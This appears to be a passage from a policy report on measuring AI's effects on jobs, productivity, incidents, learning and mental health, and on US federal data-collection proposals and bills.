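Two other findings fit an AI explanation better. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do whole tasks for them, but not in those where people mostly work with it on tasks. The decline also came from less hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs. Firms would hire fewer young workers if they were using AI for work they used to give to beginners, but a general hiring slowdown would also affect young people most.

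Reviewers interpret this mixed evidence differently. A Brookings review calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from another Stanford institute, concludes that the effect on total employment is probably small but that AI may be partly to blame for graduates' difficulties. The evidence supports little more than that, because the decline in hiring is well documented but AI's share of it could be anywhere from very little to most.

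### The Takeoff Tracker and the capital share

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also looks for signs that AI is transforming the whole economy. Its Takeoff Tracker follows 12 national indicators, including productivity growth, interest rates, electricity generation and the share of income that goes to owners of capital instead of workers. The lab grades each indicator by fixed rules, set out in *Tracking the economic singularity*, so researchers can't decide case by case what counts as unusual.

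For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then use the indicator's normal variation to simulate thousands of possible later values and see where the latest figure falls among them. A figure at or above the 80th percentile counts as mild evidence of takeoff, one at or above the 95th as strong evidence, and one at or below the 20th as evidence against it.

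In May 2026, *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) found no evidence in seven indicators, mild evidence in three and strong evidence in two. By 1 July, it had moved interest rates from no evidence to mild evidence, which changed the counts to six, four and two. The lab had also renamed the project the Transformation Tracker by then. The lab sees no decisive evidence overall.

Some indicators will get a mild or strong grade by chance. If nothing had changed since 2019 and the model were right, each would have a 15% chance of a mild grade and a 5% chance of a strong one. With 12 indicators, that gives an average of 1.8 mild grades and 0.6 strong ones. The actual counts are higher, but several indicators measure related things and tend to rise together.

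A bigger problem is that the researchers freeze the fitted line at its 2010 value and use that as the normal level in the simulations, rather than extending the line to the present. An indicator that has been rising for decades can therefore pass just by continuing to rise. For example, an indicator that has always risen by 0.3 standard deviations a year would be 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 standard deviations above its 2010 level by 2026. The 95th percentile is only about 1.6 standard deviations above that level, or somewhat more after allowing for uncertainty in the fitted line. The indicator would have crossed it by about 2016, six years before ChatGPT, without any change in its trend.

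This is how the capital share got its strong grade. According to the tracker's note, the share "continues its historical upward trend", with no mention of a faster rise. The other strong indicator, the share of software and research in the capital stock, has the same note. The lab deliberately counts a lasting trend as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving towards one in which machines do most of the work, but a lasting trend isn't evidence that AI is driving the move. To test that, the lab would have to extend the old trend to the present and check whether the capital share has risen above it. The indicator in the example would then be exactly on its trend and get no grade for takeoff.

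### Why productivity statistics may miss AI

Experiments regularly find that AI tools make people faster, but *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), gives several reasons why national statistics might not show this effect.

The gains may be small for a whole firm. If a task takes 30% of a worker's time and AI makes it 10% quicker, total hours fall by 3%, and the firm loses even that gain if the work then waits for someone's approval. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI saved 2.2% of work hours in early 2026. If workers had turned all of that time into extra output, it would have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release.

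Measuring prices is another difficulty, especially in services. Suppose a translation firm uses AI to translate twice as many pages and halves its price per page, so its revenue stays the same. Statisticians estimate real output by dividing revenue by a price index. If the index reflects the price cut, measured output doubles, but if it doesn't, neither output nor productivity appears to change.

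Statistics also tend to miss the work of reorganising a business. If a firm with 100 employees moves five of them from their normal jobs to redesign its work around AI, its output may fall by 5% while hours stay the same. The firm is building something valuable, but the accounts record only lower productivity. When the new system starts to raise output, measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. It could explain why no gain is visible yet, but the lack of a visible gain isn't evidence for it, because the figures would look the same if AI had little effect.

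Building AI raises GDP even before anyone uses the AI. The national accounts have no separate category for AI, so Soto and colleagues add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then subtract imports. If a company spends $10 billion on servers and imports $8 billion of them, GDP rises by only $2 billion. Soto and colleagues find that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the contribution varied greatly from quarter to quarter. Their method measures the effect of spending on AI, regardless of whether the data centres turn out to be useful.

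Revisions to job figures can be as large as the effect researchers are looking for. Fortune (2026) reports that in February the government cut its estimate of American job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Erik Brynjolfsson, who leads the Stanford lab, cited the revision in an article arguing that an AI productivity take-off was finally visible, since producing the same output with fewer workers means higher productivity. The 403,000 jobs removed are about 0.25% of the American total, so the revision alone would add about a quarter of a percentage point to measured productivity growth, but it doesn't show what caused the increase. The economist Torsten Slok saw no sign of AI in the figures for jobs, productivity or inflation, and in July the lab's own tracker still showed no break in productivity growth.

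### The Federal Reserve's assessments in 2026

Soto and colleagues compare productivity across industries with high, medium and low AI exposure. Output per hour grows faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the faster growth isn't a sign of AI. They conclude that the economy is in a "buildout phase", with heavy investment and rising adoption but no broad loss of jobs.

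Carollo and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve, reach a similar view. They find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on young workers and a few occupations. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly because of changes that came before generative AI. They find the clearest effect on prices. Demand from data centres has made memory chips and other components more expensive, enough to raise overall inflation. Some of the growth in AI spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

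Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed company executives for the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve Banks and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Executives may be noticing improvements that revenue figures don't reflect, or they may be too optimistic.

Economists also disagree about how large the gains will eventually be. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive gains, with the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that very large gains were unlikely, given the tasks AI could do at the time.

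Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. This is a better test than the level of productivity growth, because productivity was already growing faster in the exposed industries. Researchers would still need to apply the kind of checks they have used on the jobs data, since something other than AI could widen the gap. The evidence would be stronger if productivity rose most in the industries where AI use had grown most, and only after AI use had grown.

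## Measuring social effects

Proposals for tracking AI's social effects cover harmful incidents, learning, mental health and reliance on chatbots, public opinion, and the information people see. Most of these have some figures that are measured repeatedly, but only public opinion about AI has a series that clearly uses the same definition each time.

| Subject | Repeated figures | Main weakness as a series on AI |
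|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | Surveys that ask the same question each year | They measure what people think of AI, not what it does |
| Harmful incidents | Monthly and yearly counts from news coverage | Rules, press attention and past values change |
| Learning | National tests and reviews of experiments | Tests can't isolate AI, and each experiment studies something different |
| Mental health and reliance | Health surveys and occasional figures from developers | Surveys can't isolate AI, and developers choose what to publish |
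| Information people see | No established series | Everyone's feed is different, and outsiders can't see it |

### How an incident enters a database

The two main collections of AI incidents both rely on news coverage. People submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide what counts as an incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models for most of the sorting.

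*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five tests. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or a near miss. The system must have helped cause the harm, and at least one source must support the essential facts. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on normally fails the tests, but a court filing with citations that a chatbot invented passes.

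Editors treat each article as a report and attach all reports about one event to a single incident, so a second newspaper story or a later lawsuit doesn't add to the incident count. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the database's totals in October 2025 as 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, or about 4.4 reports per incident. Editors use their judgement in some cases. They can record a similar event involving the same system as a variant of an earlier incident or as a new one, and they can list a scam campaign and one notable fraud within it as two incidents.

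The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process in which a news service scans over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm. The models then classify each article, and the event is given the most common label, so an incident is relabeled a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a hazard.

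To merge duplicates, the system compares each new event's summary with earlier ones and picks the ten most similar. A language model then decides whether any of them belong together. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. If a newspaper reports that a chatbot contributed to a death and the family sues a month later, the OECD's monitor may list two events, while the AI Incident Database should still list one incident.

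Automated sorting can also produce serious errors. In March 2026 the monitor listed the case of an Australian who had used AI tools to design a cancer vaccine for a dog, whose tumour then shrank. The OECD's *Australian Techie Uses AI to Develop Cancer Vaccine for Dog* (2026) gives an AI-generated explanation that the use of AI directly harmed the dog. The explanation describes the harm as "positive (therapeutic)" but treats the definition of an incident as covering any effect on health. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, and the OECD's methodology gives no error rate. It also states the average number of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

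### Why a rising count may not mean more danger

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monitor recorded 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the database did in all of 2025. The number of incidents reported therefore depends heavily on the method.

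The trend is uncertain too. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older events to make them comparable with newer ones. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database keeps updating its figures for past years. For self-driving vehicles, Abraham and colleagues found that incidents were reported 170 days late on average, so the latest year will usually look too low at first.

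Even a complete set of news reports would combine three things:

recorded incidents = users × harmful events per user × share of events reported

In this constructed example, a chatbot becomes safer while its incident count more than doubles:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 200 million |
| Harmful events per million users | 20 | 12 |
| Harmful events | 2,000 | 2,400 |
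| Share reported | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 240 |
| Recorded incidents per million users | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Dividing by users removes most of the apparent rise, but risk per user still appears to rise by 20% when it actually fell by 40%. The rest of the error comes from the press reporting a larger share of events. Users may also be the wrong thing to divide by. If each person had twice as many conversations in the second year, the risk per conversation would have fallen by 70%.

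Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents are increasing in number but remain a stable share of all AI news events. This suggests that much of the increase comes from the overall growth of AI news. The stable share doesn't show that the risk is stable, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

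Better denominators are hard to find. To estimate exposure to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, Abraham and colleagues counted the users who had bookmarked eight open-source projects on the software site GitHub. They halved the weight of each bookmark every 24 months. This measures programmers' interest in those tools, but is probably a poor measure of how much people use commercial apps to make deepfakes.

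Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and the distance driven. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check whether the AI Incident Database could show when risk was rising or falling. The two sources agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The database had only 75 self-driving incidents over more than ten years, and 57% of months had none. Abraham and colleagues report that experts reading the same data could identify changes the statistical method missed. Those experts probably knew the industry's history, so they might do worse with an unfamiliar kind of harm.

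Trends by type of harm have similar problems. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share, which can fall even when the number of reports rises. For example, a theme that grew from 20 of 200 reports to 30 of 400 would fall from 10% to 7.5% of coverage.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The FAA's failure stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that neither the government nor the companies had found evidence of a cyberattack, and that the government saw no sign that the outages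 were linked. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused its outage.

Some headlines connected the outages to AI anyway. Mathis's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (2026) appeared in The Week on 18 November. Goldstein's *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026) appeared in Fortune two weeks later, with a subheading that said the outages weren't attacks. A database built from news could easily reproduce this framing.

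The NSA's outage has an indirect link to AI. AI had helped researchers find serious flaws in the programming language PHP, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems failed to restart after staff patched those flaws. The OECD's definition includes disruption to critical infrastructure that AI causes "directly or indirectly", so the OECD could reasonably count this case in its monitor. The AI Incident Database normally excludes outages unless they cause serious documented harm. The FAA's failure caused such harm, but there is no evidence that AI contributed to it.

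Even for the NSA, the effect of AI depends on what would have happened without it. If attackers had found the PHP flaws first, the damage might have been worse than an outage.

To judge whether the cluster was unusual, researchers would also need to know how often such failures normally occur. Suppose seven organisations of this size had failures that week, and that such failures occur independently and average two a week. The chance of seven or more in any one week is about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first few, and may report ones they would normally ignore. A useful series would record every outage above a fixed size and its cause, as established afterwards, with a separate category for outages caused by patches to flaws that AI had found.

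### What experiments show about learning

Effects on learning should be easier to establish, because researchers can give AI to a random group of students and compare them with the rest. Few studies do this well. The research repository at Stanford's AI Hub for Education held 1,686 papers in June 2026. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, 2026), published in November, found strong causal evidence in 52 papers, or about 3%.

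Walker, Fesler and colleagues had found 20 of these papers for an earlier edition of the review. Of the 868 papers added since then, 201 were randomised trials or similar comparisons. A language model helped choose 97 papers for people to review, and 32 met the standard. The language model may have screened out some good studies.

The results depend on how students use AI. Explanations and practice questions helped in some studies and made no difference in others. Students who had AI do the work often did worse once they had to work alone. In a study in Brazil, undergraduates with AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the ideas in it.

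One of the studies used data from an online mathematics platform to compare text questions, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with graph questions, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising text questions than graph questions, and they also did relatively worse on text questions in supervised tests. A general decline in effort or ability would probably have affected both kinds of question.

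Students often reported a better experience with AI even when they learned no more, so satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for tests. The evidence on well-being is mixed, as some tools improved resilience and social connection among university students but did not reduce depression, anxiety or stress. The studies don't show whether any learning gains last, because the successful follow-ups came only three days to a week later. Most of the new studies took place outside schools.

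Less careful reviews are much more positive. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 studies that pooled research on AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. One underlying experiment compared nursing students taught with AI for three hours a week to students who had no study sessions. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically invited research on benefits, which would tend to keep negative results out.

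The evidence is also changing quickly. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes finding only a few good studies at the start of the year, then becoming more optimistic after reading over 75 studies. But *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a trial with 2,379 American undergraduates in which access to an AI tutor lowered grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that the tutor may have displaced other learning activities.

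Repeating such reviews every year wouldn't produce a time series, because a change in their conclusions could come from different tools, students or tests. National test scores are more consistent, but they can't isolate the effect of AI, because students who use it may differ in many other ways from those who don't. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools* (Barnard, Fesler and Loeb) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of American middle and high school students had used AI for school.

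### Surveys and developers' records of conversations

Opinion surveys are the easiest measure of social effects to repeat. The Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but news coverage can make people more worried, as can their own experience.

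Surveys are less useful for rare events. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. A survey of 5,000 weekly users would include only seven or eight of them, too few to detect even a large change, and some wouldn't want to answer.

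A developer can examine far more conversations, but a small error in its detection method matters a lot when the true rate is so low. If the method wrongly flagged one in a thousand users who showed no such signs, a reported share of 0.15% would mean a true share of about 0.05%. Switching to a new detection method could therefore change the reported rate more than any change in users' mental health would.

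OpenAI's figure also doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped or harmed anyone. People in distress may turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to. In national health surveys, people who don't use chatbots answer the same questions as people who do, so researchers can compare the two groups, but a difference between them could have other causes.

Mixing reports of individual cases with summaries of wider problems can produce a meaningless trend. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The 2025 range came from 12 incidents. Six were individual cases and three were safety tests, so nearly all of the increase probably came from the other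 three, a new kind of source that summarised wider problems. One of these relied on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating harm and exposure separately and giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That would prevent the worst comparisons, but it would leave many kinds of harm without a trend estimate.

### Which measures could become reliable, and the cost to privacy

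Opinion surveys are already close to a reliable series and intrude little on privacy, because people choose whether to answer. Incident counts could become reliable for narrow categories where reporting is compulsory and use is well measured, as with self-driving cars in California. Regulators could publish collision reports with the names removed.

To measure effects on learning, researchers could repeat the same trial every year with new students and current AI tools, then give the students an equivalent test without AI. They would need only the test scores and a record of which students had access to the tools. Records of what students asked the AI would help explain the results, but would also expose children's mistakes and sometimes their personal problems.

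Sensitive conversations would be much harder to track. A developer could apply the same detection method to a random sample every quarter and publish only totals, but people would still have to read some conversations to check the method. By reading 400 flagged conversations, reviewers could estimate the share that were real cases to within about five percentage points. Finding missed cases would take far more reading. If one in 2,000 unflagged users were a missed case, reviewers would have to read the conversations of about 10,000 of them to find five. Removing names would only partly protect users' privacy, because people describe their families, jobs and illnesses. To learn what happened to users afterwards, researchers would have to link conversations to health records, which they should do only with explicit consent, and the users who agreed might not be typical.

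The information people see is the least promising subject for a reliable data series. Volunteers could install software that records their screens, but it would also capture messages from friends who had never agreed to take part. Researchers would then have to identify which posts and images AI had made, which will get harder as the fakes improve.

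## What it would take to track effects as well as inputs

Outsiders can count AI chips because the chips leave public traces in company accounts, permits and satellite images. Most evidence of AI's effects on work is in payrolls, personnel files and AI companies' logs, which outsiders can't see. Even someone with access to these records would need a comparison group to separate AI's effects from other changes.

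Errors also matter more when estimating an effect than when counting an input. If Epoch AI misses a tenth of the world's AI chips, its total is 10% too low. But an effect is the difference between two trends, so a moderate error in either one can greatly change the estimate. The 11% fall in young Americans' employment in exposed occupations is a 19% shortfall if employment would otherwise have grown by 10%, but a 6% shortfall (1 − 0.89 / 0.95) if it would have shrunk by 5%.

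Government statisticians can see many of the private records but have barely begun to use them to track AI's effects. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), a review by the think tank Equitable Growth, concludes that existing federal data can't show conclusively whether AI is changing the US labour market. Federal surveys mostly ask firms yes-or-no questions about AI, and nobody links the answers to what happens to those firms' workers.

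### Connecting AI use to workers' records

In June 2026 Goldschlag made eleven proposals for fixing this, most of which use surveys and records that already exist. The main ones would each fill a different gap:

| Proposal | What it would measure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI questions every year in the Annual Business Survey | Firms' use of AI and its reported effect on staff and skills | Results are about two years old |
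| Occupation codes in quarterly workforce records | Hiring and departures by occupation, industry and place | No information on whether AI caused a change |
| AI questions in the monthly job-turnover survey | Hires, quits and layoffs at firms that use AI | Firms have to judge which ones AI caused |
| AI questions in the monthly household survey | Who uses AI, for which tasks, at work and at home | Too few people in each occupation and age group |
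| Firms' survey answers linked to their workers' records | Employment at firms that use AI and firms that don't | Firms that adopt AI differ in other ways |
| AI companies' customer lists matched inside agencies | Employment and productivity at paying customers, by amount of use | Free and personal accounts are missing |

States collect the quarterly records through their unemployment insurance systems and share them with the Census Bureau, which publishes figures on employment, earnings, hires and departures about three quarters later. The records cover millions of workers but don't include their occupations. If a law firm replaced 20 paralegals with 20 software engineers, the published figures would show 20 departures and 20 hires but not the change in occupations.

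States could ask employers for occupation codes, as Washington state already does, but they would have to agree on a common standard. The Census Bureau could instead match the occupations people write on their income tax returns to the wage records. Goldschlag cites a 2024 project that has done much of the groundwork. A tax return gives only one occupation per year, though, so it wouldn't show exactly when someone changed jobs.

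With occupation codes alone, researchers would still have to rely on exposure scores, which Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls "conjecture" and not measurement. If firms' survey answers were linked to their workers' wage records, researchers could instead use each firm's own statement about whether it uses AI. Each firm would have to answer only once, because the wage records already cover the years before its answer and will cover the years after.

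This is the most useful of the proposals because it provides a comparison group. It is also feasible, since Humlum and Vestergaard have linked survey answers about AI to administrative records of workers' employment and pay in Denmark. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, an American think tank, recommended the same kind of link to a Senate subcommittee in July 2026, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

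Customer lists from AI companies would add data on how much each business uses AI. The Census Bureau already matches business names on patents to its own business records, and it could do the same with the customers of OpenAI or Anthropic. If employment changed more at firms that bought more AI, that would be stronger evidence that AI affects employment than a simple difference between users and non-users.

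A comparison of existing firms misses jobs at new ones. To cover new firms, Goldschlag suggests expanding a prototype that looks for signs of an AI business in applications for employer tax numbers. The government could publish the results as a regular count of potential AI start-ups. Goldschlag also proposes linking more university records to the workforce data, which would show how graduates with different degrees fare as AI spreads.

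### Counting tokens and extending the national accounts

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index, which would measure how much people use AI, not just whether they use it. AI companies already meter the tokens or queries their models process. Under the proposal, they would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the normalized token equivalent, and report totals by industry and region. Businesses that use AI wouldn't have to fill in any forms. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, could set the rules for measurement and privacy.

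Tokens are a poor measure of work, though. If a law firm switched to a model that generated ten times as many tokens to review the same contract, the firm's AI use would appear to rise tenfold. The index would also miss open models that companies run on their own computers. Goldschlag doubts that AI companies know enough about their customers to assign them to industries, because industry codes describe a single workplace and a customer may be a firm with many workplaces.

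If productivity and AI use rise together in an industry, that alone is weak evidence that AI caused the productivity gain, though Brookings suggests it probably did. An industry with growing sales may buy more AI and also produce more per hour because its staff and equipment are busier. The index would be more useful as a measure of AI use that researchers could combine with a comparison group.

For the longer term, Brookings recommends satellite accounts, which are tables that extend the national accounts without changing GDP. They would show spending on AI chips, data centres and services separately, and count more of companies' internal AI work as investment. Suppose a bank spends $10 million to prepare its records for an AI system and redesign its work around that system. The national accounts would normally treat most of this as a running cost. A satellite account could count the $10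 million as investment and estimate what the bank gets from it each year.

Satellite accounts could also cover unpaid work at home, but statisticians would need to change their usual method, which values housework by the hours people spend on it. If AI cut the time a household spent on chores from five hours a week to four, the accounts would record 20% less output even though the household did the same chores.

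### Action in Washington

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Department of Labor to lead federal work on how AI affects the workforce. Later that year, *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, described the hub's launch as pending. In July 2026 senators were still promoting a bill to require the department to set one up.

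The department has also asked technology companies and other large employers for data. *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*, a May 2026 briefing from the Conference Board, a business group, reports that the department was seeking voluntary agreements to help BLS find out whether AI is displacing workers or changing their jobs.

In March nine senators from both parties wrote to the heads of the Labor Department, BLS and the Census Bureau. According to Government Executive's *Fed agencies told to track AI’s impact on the workforce*, they suggested adding AI questions to the household survey, the job-turnover survey and the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same people for decades.

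GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and the workforce in the year to mid-March 2026, and at least three more followed by the end of June. These five would do the most for data:

| Bill | What it would produce | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | AI questions in five federal surveys, figures on moves between occupations, and disclosure of AI's role in mass layoffs | Sponsors sought support at a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026 |
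| AI DATA Act | Quarterly AI data from the Census business survey and an annual report | Referred to a Senate committee on 10 June 2026 |
| AWARE Act | BLS data on AI's effects on hiring, wages, hours and contracting | House committee approved it on 25 June 2026 |
| Workforce Transparency Act | Public data from employers that volunteer it | Introduced by early May 2026 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Reports on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled jobs due to AI | Introduced in autumn 2025 |

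The AWARE Act has gone furthest, but with little support from Democrats. Representative Tim Walberg introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as *H.R. 9381* (2026) on 22 June, and a House committee passed it three days later by 19 votes to 14. The CHRO Association's *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts* reports that only one Democrat on the committee voted for it and that BLS would start collecting data within 18 months of the bill becoming law.

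The bills differ in how good a time series they would create. U.S. Senator Jim Banks's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would require the Census Bureau to publish figures on moves into and out of at least 15 occupations. The first figures would be due within 18 months, followed by at least one quarter's figures each year, and the requirement would lapse after four years. If the bureau did only the minimum, it would publish three or four sets of figures, too few to show a trend. If it judged the series impracticable or too expensive, it could instead publish a report on the obstacles.

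The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (2026), or AI DATA Act, would require quarterly publication for ten years. It would also give three existing Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys a firmer legal basis. Kelly warns in the sponsor's summary, *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026), that current law doesn't expressly authorise some of these surveys, which leaves them vulnerable.

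The same bill would require monthly job-turnover figures by occupation, an idea that also appears in the senators' letter. Goldschlag argues against this because employers would have to break down their openings, hires and departures by occupation every month, while the quarterly wage records could provide more detail from a far larger sample. But the wage records don't include job openings, so dropping the idea would lose some information about demand for workers.

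BLS can't wait for Congress to settle these issues before deciding whether to ask about AI in its longitudinal youth survey, because it plans to start interviewing a new generation in 2027. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI’s Workforce Impacts* recommends adding AI questions before the first round begins. If BLS adds them later, it will have to rely on people's memories of how much they used AI at the start.

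### Low response rates and the burden on firms

Few firms answer the Census Bureau's biweekly survey, and The Conference Board notes that response rates for voluntary Labor Department surveys have fallen steadily. Longer forms could lower response rates further.

Record linkage avoids most of the extra burden because the government already has the wage records. The Census Bureau could also use those records to compare employment growth at firms that replied with growth at firms that didn't, which an ordinary survey can't do, and adjust the weights if the two groups differed. This comparison wouldn't show whether firms that use AI are more likely to reply.

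### Can firms say which layoffs AI caused?

Several of the bills depend on employers attributing job losses to AI. The PREPARE Act would add a statement to the notices that employers must give before certain mass layoffs. If AI was a substantial factor, the employer would have to describe the AI and give a good-faith estimate of the percentage of job losses due to it.

GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably estimate what share of job cuts AI caused. A company might close a department because sales fell, AI had made the work cheaper and a new manager wanted fewer sites, and there may be no correct percentage for each cause. Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role, since blaming AI can make a layoff look like modernisation and leaving it out can avoid criticism. Goldschlag expects companies' self-assessments to become less reliable as AI becomes part of ordinary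 work and firms forget how they operated without it.

Layoff notices would also miss slower hiring, the main source of the decline in young workers' jobs. If a company that normally hires 100 graduates a year hired only 60 because of AI, it would have no layoff to report. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would close part of this gap. According to FedScoop, it would require companies to report positions they left unfilled because of automation.

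Asking firms only whether AI raised or lowered employment also misses the size of the change. In the Census survey, over 95% of firms reported no effect, and the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. If one firm added two jobs and another cut 500, their answers would cancel out. Goldschlag and the senators want the turnover survey to collect job counts, which would at least show how large the changes are.

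It is better to ask firms only for facts they know, such as whether they use AI and when they started. Researchers can then estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing employment records. That estimate will have its own errors, but it doesn't depend on how employers explain their decisions.

### Privacy, trade secrets and money

Companies worry that shared data could expose personnel records or business plans. The PREPARE Act would limit voluntarily shared data to statistical purposes, exempt it from freedom of information requests, and bar its use in regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. These protections are strong, but they would also keep regulators from acting on problems the data revealed.

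Publishing only totals doesn't always keep a company's data confidential, because there are so few large AI developers. If a total came from two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. An agency might have to combine figures from several developers or withhold those for some industries and regions, so the published data would be less detailed than the records behind it.

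Matching customer lists raises a further privacy question because the agency would need to know which businesses bought AI. Each business's name, address and quarterly amount of use would be enough, so the agency wouldn't need their conversations, and it could remove the names after matching.

Funding is a harder problem. The PREPARE Act would authorise $53.5 million over five fiscal years, including $18 million for employment forecasts. It would provide no additional money for the survey questions, the occupation series or the research hub. The AI DATA Act would authorise "such sums as may be necessary", but Congress would still have to appropriate them. Agencies with limited budgets should therefore start by linking records they already hold, and add larger surveys only if the results justify the cost.

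### When companies stop sharing

Any voluntary source can disappear because, as Goldschlag points out, a company may decide at any time that producing public statistics is no longer worthwhile. The companies that take part may also be unrepresentative, since those cutting the most jobs have the most reason to stay out. The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* reports that several leading AI companies endorsed the Workforce Transparency Act, which would make participation voluntary for employers.

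When a company stops reporting, an agency can still estimate growth by comparing only the companies that reported in both quarters. Suppose developers report 100 units of AI use in one quarter, and a company responsible for 30 of them then withdraws. If the others grow from 70 to 77 units, the raw total falls by 23%, but use at the remaining companies has grown by 10%. The agency should publish the 10% figure and state how much of the market it covers. Applying that figure to the whole market assumes that the missing company grew at the same rate as the rest.

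Contracts could require companies to give a year's notice before withdrawing, which would give the agency time to find a replacement source and run the two side by side. If the figures became important for policy, Congress could make reporting compulsory for the largest developers. That would prevent withdrawals and reduce selection bias, but companies would probably resist it more than a voluntary scheme.

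### A series the Census Bureau could publish

In its business survey, run every two weeks, the Census Bureau already asks firms whether they use AI. It could build one useful series by adding a single question about when they started using it.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Unit | Percentage gap in employment since the year before adoption, between new AI users and similar non-users, for all workers and for ages 22 to 25 |
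| Sources | Two-weekly business survey for AI use, state wage records for employment |
| New user | A firm that started using AI in any business function in the past 12 months |
| Comparison group | Firms that don't use AI, matched by industry, size and region |
| Frequency | Quarterly, with a new set of firms each year, followed for three years |
| Delay | About three quarters |
| Revisions | One scheduled revision after a year, with all earlier versions kept online |
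| Changes of method | Once a year at most, with old and new versions side by side for four quarters |
| Publisher | Census Bureau |
| Legal basis | Existing census law and agreements with states, reinforced by the AI DATA Act if it passes |

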